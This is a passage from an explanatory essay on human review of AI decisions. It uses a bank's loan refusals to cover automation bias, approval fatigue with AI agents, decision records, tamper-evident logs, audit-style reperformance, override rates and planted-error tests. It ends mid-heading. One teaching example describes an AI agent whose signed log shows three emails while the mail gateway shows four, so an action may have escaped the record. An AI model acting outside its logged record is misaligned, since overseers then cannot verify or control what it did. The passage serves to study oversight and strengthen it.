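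Finally, errors may be rare. If the bank's system is wrong in one case out of fifty, an officer who approves everything without looking will be right 98% of the time, and experience will lead her to see checking as a waste of effort. This problem gets worse as the AI improves. Laboratory results may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors at work, because errors were common in the experiments. Nearly a quarter of the doctors' drafts contained errors, as did at least 30% of the outputs in the radiology experiment. An officer who sees one bad recommendation a week could easily do worse than people who saw one every few minutes.

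*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss something the system did not flag. Most of the experiments here measure only errors of commission. If our bank has officers review refusals but not approvals, nobody will notice the loans it should not have made.

### Approving what AI agents do

A reviewer faces all these difficulties at once when supervising an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps and asks for permission along the way. Reviewers who receive request after request may pay less attention to each, a problem often called approval fatigue. The reviewer in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, who approves three hundred proposals a day, is clearly at risk of it. If one proposal in a hundred is wrong, this reviewer has to find three bad proposals among 297 good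 ones every day.

An agent's later steps also depend on its earlier ones. If it picks the wrong customer's account at the start, the next five steps may all look sensible to someone who sees them one at a time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists systems that act on their own across several steps among the new challenges for oversight.

However, the experiments above tested people on single outputs (a scan, a draft or a pair of applicants). Approval fatigue probably makes reviewers catch fewer errors when they oversee agents, but these studies did not measure that effect, and the figure of 35% to 45% of faulty drafts is not an estimate of it.

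### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most popular idea is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments. The effect was small in the radiology experiment, where wrong advice misled radiologists in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and 33.9% when they judged the scan first, a difference of four cases out of 180. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer far less often, in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Everyone in that experiment answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the low rates may have more to do with the task than with the order. Judging first also takes up most of the time the bank bought the system to save.

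Explanations have had mixed results. In the radiology experiment they lowered both rates. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that in an earlier study of clinicians, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from biased AI predictions. The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade, but still followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. *Trusting the Tool* offers a plausible way to reconcile such findings, which is that explanations help when they make the AI's output easy to check compared with doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase over-reliance. Ruth would know which bank statement to check if the explanation were "Refused because of an unpaid debt to a phone company", but probably not if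 it were "Payment history: −0.4".

Warnings alone don't seem to help reviewers much. Before the knee experiment, the researchers showed clinicians examples of wrong diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. The clinicians still made more mistakes in those cases.

The researchers then estimated the effect of withholding the AI diagnoses most likely to mislead clinicians. Hiding 16 of the 200 would have prevented 41.7% of the cases in which clinicians abandoned a right answer because of the AI, while losing only 3.2% of the AI's useful corrections. Total mistakes would have fallen by just 8.6%. These estimates came from answers clinicians had already given, not a new trial. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation, found that hiding weak outputs helped when the human was better than the AI, but not when the AI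 was better.

Many people also recommend lighter workloads and written reasons. Both seem sensible, but firm measurements are harder to find. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of other reviews, finds that they mostly present remedies as recommendations or design principles and do not bring together evidence of how well they work. Written reasons could backfire if the bank requires them only from officers who override the system. Agreeing would then be even easier by comparison, and the labelling experiment suggests that officers would do it more often. The bank should require reasons for both agreeing and overriding, or for neither.

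### When the AI is better than the reviewer

So far the reviewer's job has been to catch mistakes. She can also make them, by overriding an AI that was right. Suppose there are only two possible answers, as with granting or refusing a loan. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after her review is:

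*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. When the AI is usually right, *f* has to be tiny.

If an AI gets 50 of 1,000 loan applications wrong and a loan officer catches half of those errors, she corrects 25 decisions. If she also overturns 4% of the 950 correct recommendations, she adds 38 errors. The bank ends up with 63 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without her review. She has also overridden the system 63 times, so anyone reading the log would think she was an unusually independent reviewer. If a new version of the software makes only ten errors in 1,000 applications and she still catches half, she must wrongly overturn fewer than five of the 990 correct recommendations to reduce the total number of errors.

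The knee clinicians easily passed this test, catching about two-thirds of the AI's errors and giving a wrong answer on fewer than 1% of the scans it had diagnosed correctly. Other professionals have done worse. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Most of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's advice.

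The bank may still need the reviewer after its software becomes more accurate than she is, because loan decisions should also be fair. In the lending half of that experiment, the generic AI was right 91.7% of the time and the fair one 84.5%, but the generic AI was also given the applicant's gender and nationality. A loan officer who overrode it to avoid discriminating might well make its predictions less accurate, and would be right to do so. The bank also cannot easily tell whether its software is better than its officers, because it has no repayment record for the people it refused.

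### What review is still good for

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. A person can take over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence (handover), spot its errors (error detection), or work with it to do better than either would alone (synergy). The knee clinicians achieved synergy, but most organisations would be unwise to assume their staff do. Handover is less demanding because nobody has to find a hidden mistake.

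For a bank, that suggests using officers on unusual cases. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues did improve when they received contextual information that a doctor might have but the AI did not. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, consider human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. The people checking exam answers also preferred to concentrate on borderline marks and the AI's known weaknesses. The bank could similarly send officers only the applications with self-employed applicants, conflicting documents or scores near the cut-off. It would then have to admit that nobody had reviewed the rest, and accept whatever legal duties come with solely automated decisions.

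A reviewer can also hear challenges from the people a decision affects. The man with the old debt knows that he paid it, and if he can show an officer the bank statement, she does not need to notice the problem with the score herself. She also does not need to be good at spotting errors to explain a refusal, though she does need access to the real reasons for it. Green has doubts about relying on challenges because they put the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use their right to challenge, and because a remedy can be slow to arrive.

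But he does not want to abolish human review. He proposes that a public agency publish its case for an algorithm before adopting it, including evidence that the planned oversight works, and wait for public review and approval. Few organisations could produce that evidence today. If our bank had to meet the same standard, it would need to know how often its officers catch wrong refusals before it let them sign off on refusals.

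## What the record of a single decision can show

To show an applicant whether anybody read his file, the bank needs a decision record, the stored facts about one decision, because a catch rate cannot show this. The log entry for the nine-second refusal holds only a user name, a score and two times. The bank could store much more, and most of it would be useful, but some of what the applicant wants to know will not appear in any record.

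### What to store about one refusal

The table lists ten items the bank could keep about the credit officer's decision, and which of the four claims each supports.

| Item | What the bank would store | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated identity | Her login, confirmed by a second check such as a code sent to her phone | She signed |
| System version and settings | The model version, the cut-off score and the date of the last change | She signed this recommendation and not a later one |
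| Inputs | The application, bank statements and credit file as they stood that day | She could have reached another result, provided she could open them |
| Output as displayed | A copy of her screen, with any reasons and warnings | She could have reached another result |
| Time on screen | When the recommendation appeared and when she clicked | She had time to reach another result; weakly, she examined the case |
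| Documents opened | Which files she opened, when and for how long | She examined the case |
| Edits | The decision or letter before and after her changes | She examined the case |
| Reasons | Her explanation, written at the time | She examined the case |
| Authority to override | Her lending limit and permissions at that minute | She could have reached another result |
| What happened next | When the refusal took effect, and any complaint or correction | She could still have stopped it; over many cases, reviews catch errors |

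A single record cannot prove that reviews catch errors at a known rate, because a rate has to be measured across many cases. The table also has little on reviewers' competence and independence. The evidence for those is in training files and managers' emails.

A record can easily omit the output as it was displayed. A database may hold the score and its reasons even though the officer's screen showed only the score. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, one contributor points out that what a reviewer saw, and whether she could still intervene, can be observed only at the moment of decision. Documents written later cannot establish these facts if they were not recorded at the time.

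The system version also matters, because the bank may replace the model before anyone complains. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a running ledger that links each model version and deployment to the approvals and waivers behind it. Authority needs its own entry, because a login proves who the officer is without showing what she was allowed to lend. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which identifies an actor, from authority, which defines what the actor may do.

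For edits, *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) suggests recording the original, the exact changes, the result, the reviewer, the reasons and the time. It also suggests marking whether the reviewer refined the same decision or substituted a different one. At the bank, this marker would distinguish an officer who softened the wording of a refusal letter from one who granted the loan.

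The list of documents opened is more useful for disproving a review than for proving one. If the officer says she read the bank statements but a complete log shows that nobody opened them, she has to explain how she read them, for example on paper. But skipping documents is not necessarily careless. Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, logged 29 physicians reviewing three complicated patients, whose notes ran from 997 to 3,050 pages. The physicians opened an average of 8.3 notes per review and got much of their other information from summaries.

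### Reconstructing a case on demand

A bank may believe it stores all this and discover otherwise when a regulator asks. In March 2026 Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposed a way to find out sooner, in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. A proof drill is a recurring, timed exercise in which staff from several departments take one recent case and assemble a small file that an independent reviewer can follow from start to finish. The file contains four groups of records:

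1. **What happened:** the input, the system's output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times.
2. **What system was in force:** the model version, its instructions, the settings that shaped its behaviour and the approval for any important change.
3. **What the outcome relied on:** the inputs that made a real difference, and where they came from.
4. **Who was accountable and what the organisation learned:** the person responsible for review and escalation, the checks carried out, monitoring data for the period, and the reasons for any important changes made afterwards.

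Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some processes, with the limit depending on the risk. At the bank, a team might receive an application number on Monday morning and have until Thursday morning to produce the file. To keep the exercise small, he would apply it only where the AI changed a consequential step. He would also let organisations redact sensitive data if the evidence remains traceable. He worries that organisations will meet rules such as the AI Act's logging requirements with documents that cannot explain an individual case.

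If the team fails, the bank has found a gap in its controls that somebody should fix before a retest. Bouzoukas says explicitly that failure does not prove wrongdoing. For example, the officer might have read every page of the applicant's file even though the bank cannot say which version of the model scored him.

Passing does not prove that the review was good, either. Dana's eight-second approval could pass easily, with a well-ordered file showing that she saw only a score.

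The value of a pass also depends on who picks the case. The lending department would probably pick a tidy one, so somebody outside the department should draw it at random. I would also want the bank to try some old cases, because a lawsuit may concern a loan refused three years ago using a model the bank has since deleted.

The team should collect existing records, not write new ones. An explanation written during the drill may be accurate, but *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) notes that a reader cannot tell a late record from a rationalisation. One of the automatic checks it proposes flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision it describes.

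### Why an unaltered record may not be enough

Vendors often advertise tamper-proof logs. These protect record integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered a record since it was made. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The bank could still rebuild the chain without being detected, unless an outsider holds a fingerprint from the original chain to compare.

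A log can pass this test and still be incomplete. In a teaching example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a firm whose AI agent sends emails states that "a person approves every external email". The agent's log is signed, its hash chain is intact, and it lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Without another record, nobody can say whether the missing email broke the firm's policy.

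Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that a log cannot establish that a person approved every action if the party under audit writes all the records. If that party leaves out an unapproved action, the auditor sees the same log as if the action had never taken place. The auditor therefore needs a second record from somebody else. *Hearsay* (2026) audited sixteen AI agent frameworks and found that none provided one, because the software that runs the agent was the only writer of the agent's record.

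The bank's lending department could compare its review log with the refusal letters sent by a separate mailing system. If there were 1,000 letters and 990 reviews, at least ten applicants would have been refused without a logged review.

Entries can also be false from the start. If the officer ticks "I have read the bank statements" without opening them, a hash chain will protect that false statement as well as it would a true one. Brandes wrote software checks for whether a decision record is complete and consistent, then constructed a false record that passed them all. Checking whether an entry is true requires evidence from outside the record, such as the document log or a witness.

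### Was a human able to intervene?

Even if the bank's log is unaltered, complete and true, it may be no use for answering the question somebody asks. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report from July (Janssen, 2026), distinguishes a record's integrity from its answerability, which is whether its contents are enough to settle a particular question. Janssen's criterion works in three steps.

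The first step is to choose a yes-or-no question about particular events and how they relate to each other, such as "Did protected data leave the building?" The question "Is the lending system fair?" is unsuitable because it concerns a pattern across many decisions.

The next step is to check whether the record's contents determine the answer. They do if some procedure could reach the right answer from the record in every case the question covers. No such procedure exists if two situations would leave identical records but have different answers.

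Finally, Janssen thinks the record must have two features. One is typing, which labels each event with its legal category. The other is the relation on which the answer depends, such as where information came from, who had authority, or whether a permission was valid at the time.

One of his own examples is "Was a human able to intervene?" Imagine that the bank's tamper-proof log says that the system recommended refusal at 14:02:10, that user 208 clicked "approve" at 14:02:19, and that the application's status changed to "refused" one second later. These entries fit at least two situations:

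- User 208 is a senior officer who may lend to anyone. She could have clicked "grant", and she could have reversed the refusal until the letters went out that evening.
- User 208 is a junior officer who may not lend below a certain score. The only other button on her screen was "next case".

A human was able to intervene in the first situation but not in the second. The log is the same in both, so it cannot show whether a human was able to intervene, even if it is made harder to tamper with.

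According to Janssen, the truth of an oversight claim depends on whether a person had authority and a usable chance to intervene at the decision point. The bank would therefore need to label the click as a human review of a credit decision rather than, say, an acknowledgement that the officer had seen a message. It would also need to link the click to her authority to grant the loan at 14:02:19 and to the period in which she could still have stopped the refusal.

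Even then, "usable" is a matter of judgement, not quite the plain question of fact that the criterion implies. The record can show that she had nine seconds, but somebody still has to decide whether that was enough.

Janssen claims only that typing and relation are necessary. A record with both may still be incomplete, wrongly labelled or dishonest. For example, the bank's software could label every click "human review", including Dana's.

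One may object that this is close to a truism, because a record cannot settle a question if it lacks the relevant facts. Janssen admits that his criterion may be trivial and proposes an experiment to find out. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions about the same cases. One panel would get a plain action log, another the log plus a map of where information came from, and the third a record with both typing and relations. If the panel with the plain log did as well as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial. The July report contains no results because he had not yet recruited the panels, and no later results seem to have appeared.

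*Brain API* (2026) considers six questions an auditor might ask about an automated decision. Two could be answered from a log that held only the request and the verdict, and all six from a fuller decision record. The same people designed the record and chose the questions, so this is closer to a demonstration than a test.

I think the criterion is most useful before the bank builds its log. If the bank starts from the questions a court or regulator will probably ask, it will notice that nobody is storing the officers' lending limits. A bank that has not done this may still win its case, since a court can read an incomplete log alongside the lending manual and the officer's testimony. But the bank will then depend on old manuals and on how well the officer remembers one afternoon out of hundreds.

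### Attention and judgement

No item in the table directly shows whether the officer paid attention or used her judgement. Both happen in her head, so the bank can only infer them from what she did.

Eye tracking can show that a reviewer looked at something but not that she noticed it, and few banks will ever have evidence that good. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The researchers had inserted an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that twelve of them had looked straight at it.

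People miss things in text as well. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four written scan reports and three minutes for each. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. Half of the physicians saw a version with a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them noticed it. The others saw a version with a normal finding about the patient's pupils between two sentences about bones, and only 21.7% of them noticed it.

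These experiments don't measure how often loan officers miss things. The physicians had no reason to expect a stray sentence, and some may have seen it without mentioning it. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, stress that failing to notice something unexpected differs from missing something one is looking for, and that many medical studies conflate the two. An officer whose job includes checking for repaid debts ought to do better. Still, a log showing that Ruth had the right bank statement open for two minutes proves only that the payment was in front of her.

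### What review times can prove

Computer logs generally record times accurately. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared log times with those noted by observers at 101 clinic visits, and the two were close. But the length of time recorded is not a reliable measure of how carefully someone reviewed a decision.

A long viewing time may only mean that the officer left the page open while away from the desk. Emén and colleagues warn that their "time spent" is how long a page stayed open, whether the physician was reading, writing or thinking. Software can try to exclude idle time, but it needs a rule for what counts as idle. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of earlier studies, reports that one major vendor uses a threshold of five seconds without activity. Under a rule like that, an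 officer who reads a page for a minute without touching the mouse could appear to have spent almost no time on it.

Even real deliberation does not guarantee a better check. In an experiment reported in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer when more depended on the result, but they also tended to rely more on the AI when it was wrong. An officer who spends ten minutes on a case may spend that time persuading herself that the AI's score must be right.

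A short review may still be an expert one. *World of ScoreCraft* (2025) studied technologists who classify short stretches of sleep recordings with advice from an AI. By its figures, they took only about two seconds for each stretch, a pace that would look like rubber-stamping to anyone who didn't know the work. Yet on standard recordings they took 0.3 seconds longer when the advice was wrong, which suggests that they were checking it.

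It is hard to tell from decision time alone whether a fast approval was expert or careless. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found no obvious cut-off in decision times that would identify the participants suspected of clicking without looking. Participants also took only a little over half as long to decide when the AI agreed with their own first choice as when it disagreed, so a fast approval may mean that the officer already agreed.

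Timing can rule out some claims, such as that the officer read a forty-page file in nine seconds. If she had the file open for half an hour, the bank can say little more than that she had time to read it.

### What written reasons can prove

Many written reasons are boilerplate, which makes them weaker evidence of judgement than they appear. EU law requires online platforms to tell users why they have removed a post or restricted an account. Brandes used a language model to classify 25 such statements from 25 platforms, and checked its work. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule it had allegedly broken. Under a stricter definition of an explanation, 24 lacked one. A bank's equivalent would be "The application does not meet our lending criteria", which an officer could write about any refusal without opening the file.

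A specific reason, such as "Phone company debt still unpaid, and no payment in the March to June statements", used to be much better evidence than a general one that the officer had examined the file. An AI with access to the file can now write that sentence in a second, and the bank's own software may offer it as a draft. A specific reason therefore shows that someone or something has processed the file, but not that the officer has.

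The bank can make copying harder by asking for the officer's view, and recording it, before showing her the recommendation. She could not then copy the system's explanation, although she could still guess or ask another chatbot. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats the share of decisions with such a record as one indicator of effective review.

A reason is more convincing when other records support it. If Ruth writes that she telephoned the applicant on Tuesday, the phone log should show the call. If she writes "debt unpaid" when the statement in the file shows the payment, she has probably repeated the software's error.

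### Surveillance and working for the log

A record this detailed also shows how the officer spends the working day. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 47% said their organisations kept records partly to monitor or improve staff performance. Some described colleagues who had become depressed or less focused, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling". A bank could easily introduce screen logging to protect applicants and then use it to find its slowest officers, which would push all officers towards shorter reviews.

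People also change their behaviour to suit the record. In the same survey, 23% said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent had seen people alter information in bulk to meet their targets and change it back after the audit. An officer who knows that the bank counts minutes and opened documents can open every document and let the time pass without reading them.

She might even make worse decisions to look independent. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people who were made more concerned about their image followed an AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and did worse. When they rejected the advice, which they knew was 85% accurate, they relied on their own answers, which were right only about a quarter of the time. If the bank rewards overrides, some will probably be made just to look independent.

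Record-keeping is not always unwelcome, though this doesn't remove the problem. Of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents, 58% said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of those considered the changes positive. But the respondents were people who work with the systems, not specifically reviewers whose screens are logged.

The bank can also collect less data and restrict who sees it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends records that are tamper-evident enough for an audit but minimal enough for privacy, with access based on each person's role. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations could restrict the use of such records for monitoring workers. An investigator looking into a complaint might then see how long Dana spent on that case, but her manager could not use the records to rank the team by speed.

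The bank would do better to focus more on the conditions of the review than on the reviewer. It can store what her screen showed, what she had authority to do and how many cases were waiting, and it doesn't need to count her keystrokes or film her face to do so. Those records are better evidence of whether she could have caught the error, and she can't fake them by leaving a document open.

The record may also protect Dana. If the applicant's case goes to court, a record showing that she was given only a score and an eight-second limit would be the best evidence that she never had a fair chance to help him. She should be able to get a copy without asking her manager.

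## What testing a review process can show

Even a complete record of one refusal does not show how often the bank's officers catch errors. To find that out, someone has to test the review process, as financial auditors have long done with human reviews.

In the United States, auditors of larger public companies must give an opinion on each company's internal controls, which are its procedures for preventing or detecting errors in the accounts. Many of these are "management review controls", in which a manager compares the month's figures with a budget or last year's results, investigates large differences and signs. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates these auditors, reported that in 46 of 309 audits from its 2010 inspections, the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the controls. Later inspections found similar problems, and the PCAOB's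 staff responded with *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013). They wrote that checking that somebody signed off on a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness".

### What auditors look for instead

An auditor first considers whether the review is designed so that a manager who did everything the company asks would catch a serious error. That depends partly on how precise the review is. A manager who compares sales product by product will notice more than one who looks only at the company total, and a review meant to find errors is more precise than one meant only to explain differences. It also depends on which differences the manager has to investigate. If an error of $1 million would matter and she only looks into differences above $950,000, she could easily miss several smaller errors that add up to more than $1 million. The auditor also considers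 whether the manager has the competence and authority for the job, whether she does the review often enough, and whether the reports she relies on are accurate and complete.

The auditor then picks some actual reviews and checks what steps the manager took to find and investigate differences, what she concluded, and whether anybody corrected the errors.

The most demanding check is reperformance, in which an independent person repeats a review from the same material and compares the results. PCAOB staff give the example of a company with four branches. Each month, the financial controller of each branch compares its expenses with last year's and with the forecast, and investigates differences above a set threshold. The auditor takes a few of these reviews, obtains the information the controller used, repeats the analysis and checks whether the controller found the same problems.

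The 2013 alert is staff guidance and created no rules, but its principle still stands. The current standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce. The tests, from weakest to strongest, are asking people about the control, watching them work, inspecting documents and reperforming the control. Asking alone is never enough to show that a control works. An amendment that takes effect on 15 December 2026 does not change these paragraphs. The PCAOB's agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, includes no project to revise the standard, though staff plan to write guidance on companies' use of AI in financial reporting.

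Inspectors also still enforce this requirement. In a May report, the PCAOB (2026) repeatedly criticised the audit firm KPMG for not evaluating "the specific review procedures" that reviewers had performed. The PCAOB (2026) made the same criticism of PricewaterhouseCoopers in June. At one KPMG client, an internal team checked the risk ratings of a sample of the client's commercial loans every year. The team had not finished the year's planned reviews, and KPMG's testing did not account for this.

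### The same test at the bank

An auditor's questions carry over to loan refusals fairly well.

| What an auditor would examine | What the bank would need to show |
|---|---|
| Precision | Officers review individual applications, and their job is to find wrong recommendations |
| Criteria for investigation | A rule for when to open the documents, such as whenever an old debt decides the outcome |
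| Competence and authority | Training in how the system goes wrong, and a lending limit high enough to grant the loan |
| Information | Checks that the credit data on the screen are complete and up to date |
| Steps taken | For a sample of cases, what the officer looked into and how she resolved it |
| Follow-up | Corrected decisions reached the applicants, and the provider heard about recurring faults |
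| Reperformance | A second officer's decisions on the same files |

An auditor could fail Dana's review without testing any cases. Dana sees only a score, so she cannot find the repaid debt even if she does everything the bank asks. Ruth's review is well designed, but the bank would still have to test whether she finds such facts.

Under AS 2201, an auditor also may not conclude that a control works because other tests of the accounts found no errors. Similarly, the bank can't conclude that its reviews work because few applicants complain, since most applicants who are wrongly refused never learn of the mistake.

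The analogy fails in some places, though. A manager reviewing expenses can compare them with a budget, but someone reviewing a single application has no equivalent. Auditors also look for errors large enough to matter to investors, and a control can count as effective even if it sometimes fails. A wrongly refused loan makes no visible difference to a bank's accounts, but it may matter a great deal to the applicant. A bank could therefore pass a financial audit with a review process that is unfair to many of its applicants.

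Companies also complain about how much documentation auditors ask for. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) draws on 32 interviews with finance staff at eight companies and with their auditors. The finance staff felt that they had to document every detail of their data and reasoning, that each new document only led to more questions, and that the extra paperwork had reached the point of severely diminishing returns. The complaint is not surprising, since organisations linked to accountants and finance executives supported the research, but it is plausible because a longer form does not improve a judgement. A bank with money to spend on oversight would probably learn more from repeating some reviews than from asking officers to write more about each one.

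### Why an override rate says so little

Many organisations would rather use a number they already have, the override rate, which is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, the *AI Risk Management Framework Playbook* from the US standards agency NIST recommends keeping statistics on this rate.

Suppose the bank's officers override 1% of recommendations. With *e* again standing for the AI's error rate, *c* for the share of errors caught and *f* for the share of correct outputs overturned, the override rate is:

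*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Very different values can produce the same 1%. The table shows three possibilities for 10,000 recommendations.

| | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Overrides | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 1% of cases, officers catch every error | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| AI wrong in 10%, officers catch a tenth of the errors | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
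| AI wrong in 10%, officers overturn only correct outputs | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1,100 |

The bank's log would show 100 overrides in each case.

Changes in the rate are ambiguous too. If it falls from 4% to 1%, the provider may have improved the software, or the officers may have stopped checking. Similarly, fewer inspection findings against auditors could mean better audits or gentler inspections. The PCAOB's inspectors cited AS 2201 against KPMG 36 times in 2023 and 15 times in 2025, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions whether the recent improvement at the largest firms is too good to be true.

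The override rate is still useful as a warning sign. If one officer overrides nothing all year while colleagues with similar cases override 5%, her manager should find out why.

### Repeating a sample of reviews

The override rate doesn't measure how many errors remain among the recommendations that officers accepted. The bank can estimate this by having someone reperform the review on a random sample of them. In the second row of the table, officers accepted 9,900 recommendations, of which 900 were wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about 27 errors. In the first row, it would contain none.

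Insurance Thought Leadership raises the concern that organisations review a shrinking share of decisions as AI produces more of them. This leaves applicants less protected, because nobody corrects the errors outside the sample, but it matters much less for measuring the error rate. A random sample of 300 gives nearly as good an estimate for 100,000 decisions as for 10,000.

The second officer should see neither the AI's recommendation nor the first officer's decision, since either could sway her. She should also not report to the manager of the team she is checking. PCAOB staff note that people who test a control are less objective if they report to whoever runs it.

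Even so, a disagreement does not prove that the first officer was wrong. Two sensible officers can differ over a self-employed applicant with irregular income, and somebody then has to decide which was right, if either was. Both can also make the same mistake, particularly if the file contains errors.

### Planting errors on purpose

In a seeded-error test, the tester already knows the right answer. The bank would give its officers wrong recommendations, without marking them as wrong, and count how many the officers catch.

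Airports have done this for years. The principle is older than airport security. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, cites a 1964 work by Broadbent on people who monitor radar or inspect factory goods. In airports, the method is called threat image projection. Software adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image; otherwise, staff search the bag. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few of the fake threats need more training.

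Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than from chance. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the tests were hard enough. That is adequate for a first indication, but they recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. By the formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take roughly 170 tests per screener, and reaching 0.9 roughly 390.

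They also checked whether screeners who are good at finding fake threats are good at finding real ones. The airport had sent people through security with real prohibited items almost 1,200 times, and screeners' scores on the fake threats predicted how well they did on these tests. An earlier study found this link in one set of data but not in another, so the question is not fully settled. A bank could run a similar check by comparing officers' scores on planted errors with the results of reperformance.

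Planted errors can also help reviewers catch real ones. People tend to miss things they rarely see, and the fake threats give screeners more to find. The catch rate may therefore fall again if the bank stops testing.

A bank would collect results much more slowly than an airport. If 3% of files contain a planted error and Ruth reviews fourteen files a day, she will need about a working year to see 100 planted errors. An officer who rushes through 300 files a day would see 100 in under twelve days. The officers with enough time to review properly are therefore the hardest to score individually. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends combining results into larger samples and using a large, representative set of test images.

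The bank must also include correct recommendations and count how many of them the officers overturn. Otherwise an officer could get a perfect score by overriding everything.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the bank plants 20 wrong refusals and the officers catch all of them. Their true catch rate could still be below 100%, because they may have been lucky. If the true rate is *c*, and catching one error does not affect the chance of catching the next, the chance of catching all *n* errors is *cⁿ*. The 95% lower bound is the value of *c* at which this chance is only 5%:

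*c* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the officers catch all 20 planted errors, the bank can claim with 95% confidence that they catch at least about 86% of errors. If their true catch rate were any lower, they would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. To support a claim of at least 95% with the same confidence, the bank needs 59 planted errors and no misses, and to support 99% it needs 299 and no misses.

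If the officers miss some, the bound is the value of *c* at which the chance of *m* or fewer misses is 5%:

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *m*) C(*n*, *i*) (1 − *c*)^*i* *c*^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* errors they miss. Most statistics software will solve this.

| Planted errors | Missed | Catch rate in the test | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 86% |
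| 20 | 2 | 90% | 72% |
| 59 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| 59 | 1 | 98% | 92% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% | 84% |

A bank that tells its board "our officers catch 90% of errors" after a test with 20 cases should add that the true figure could easily be 75%. If the officers miss one of 59 planted errors, the bank should not rerun the test and report only a perfect round. To allow for one miss and still support a 95% catch rate, it should plan for 93 planted errors from the start.

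These bounds apply to the team's average, which can be high even if one officer is weak. If ten officers get two planted errors each, an officer who catches only half of all errors still has a one-in-four chance of catching both.

### Realistic errors and reviewers who know about the test

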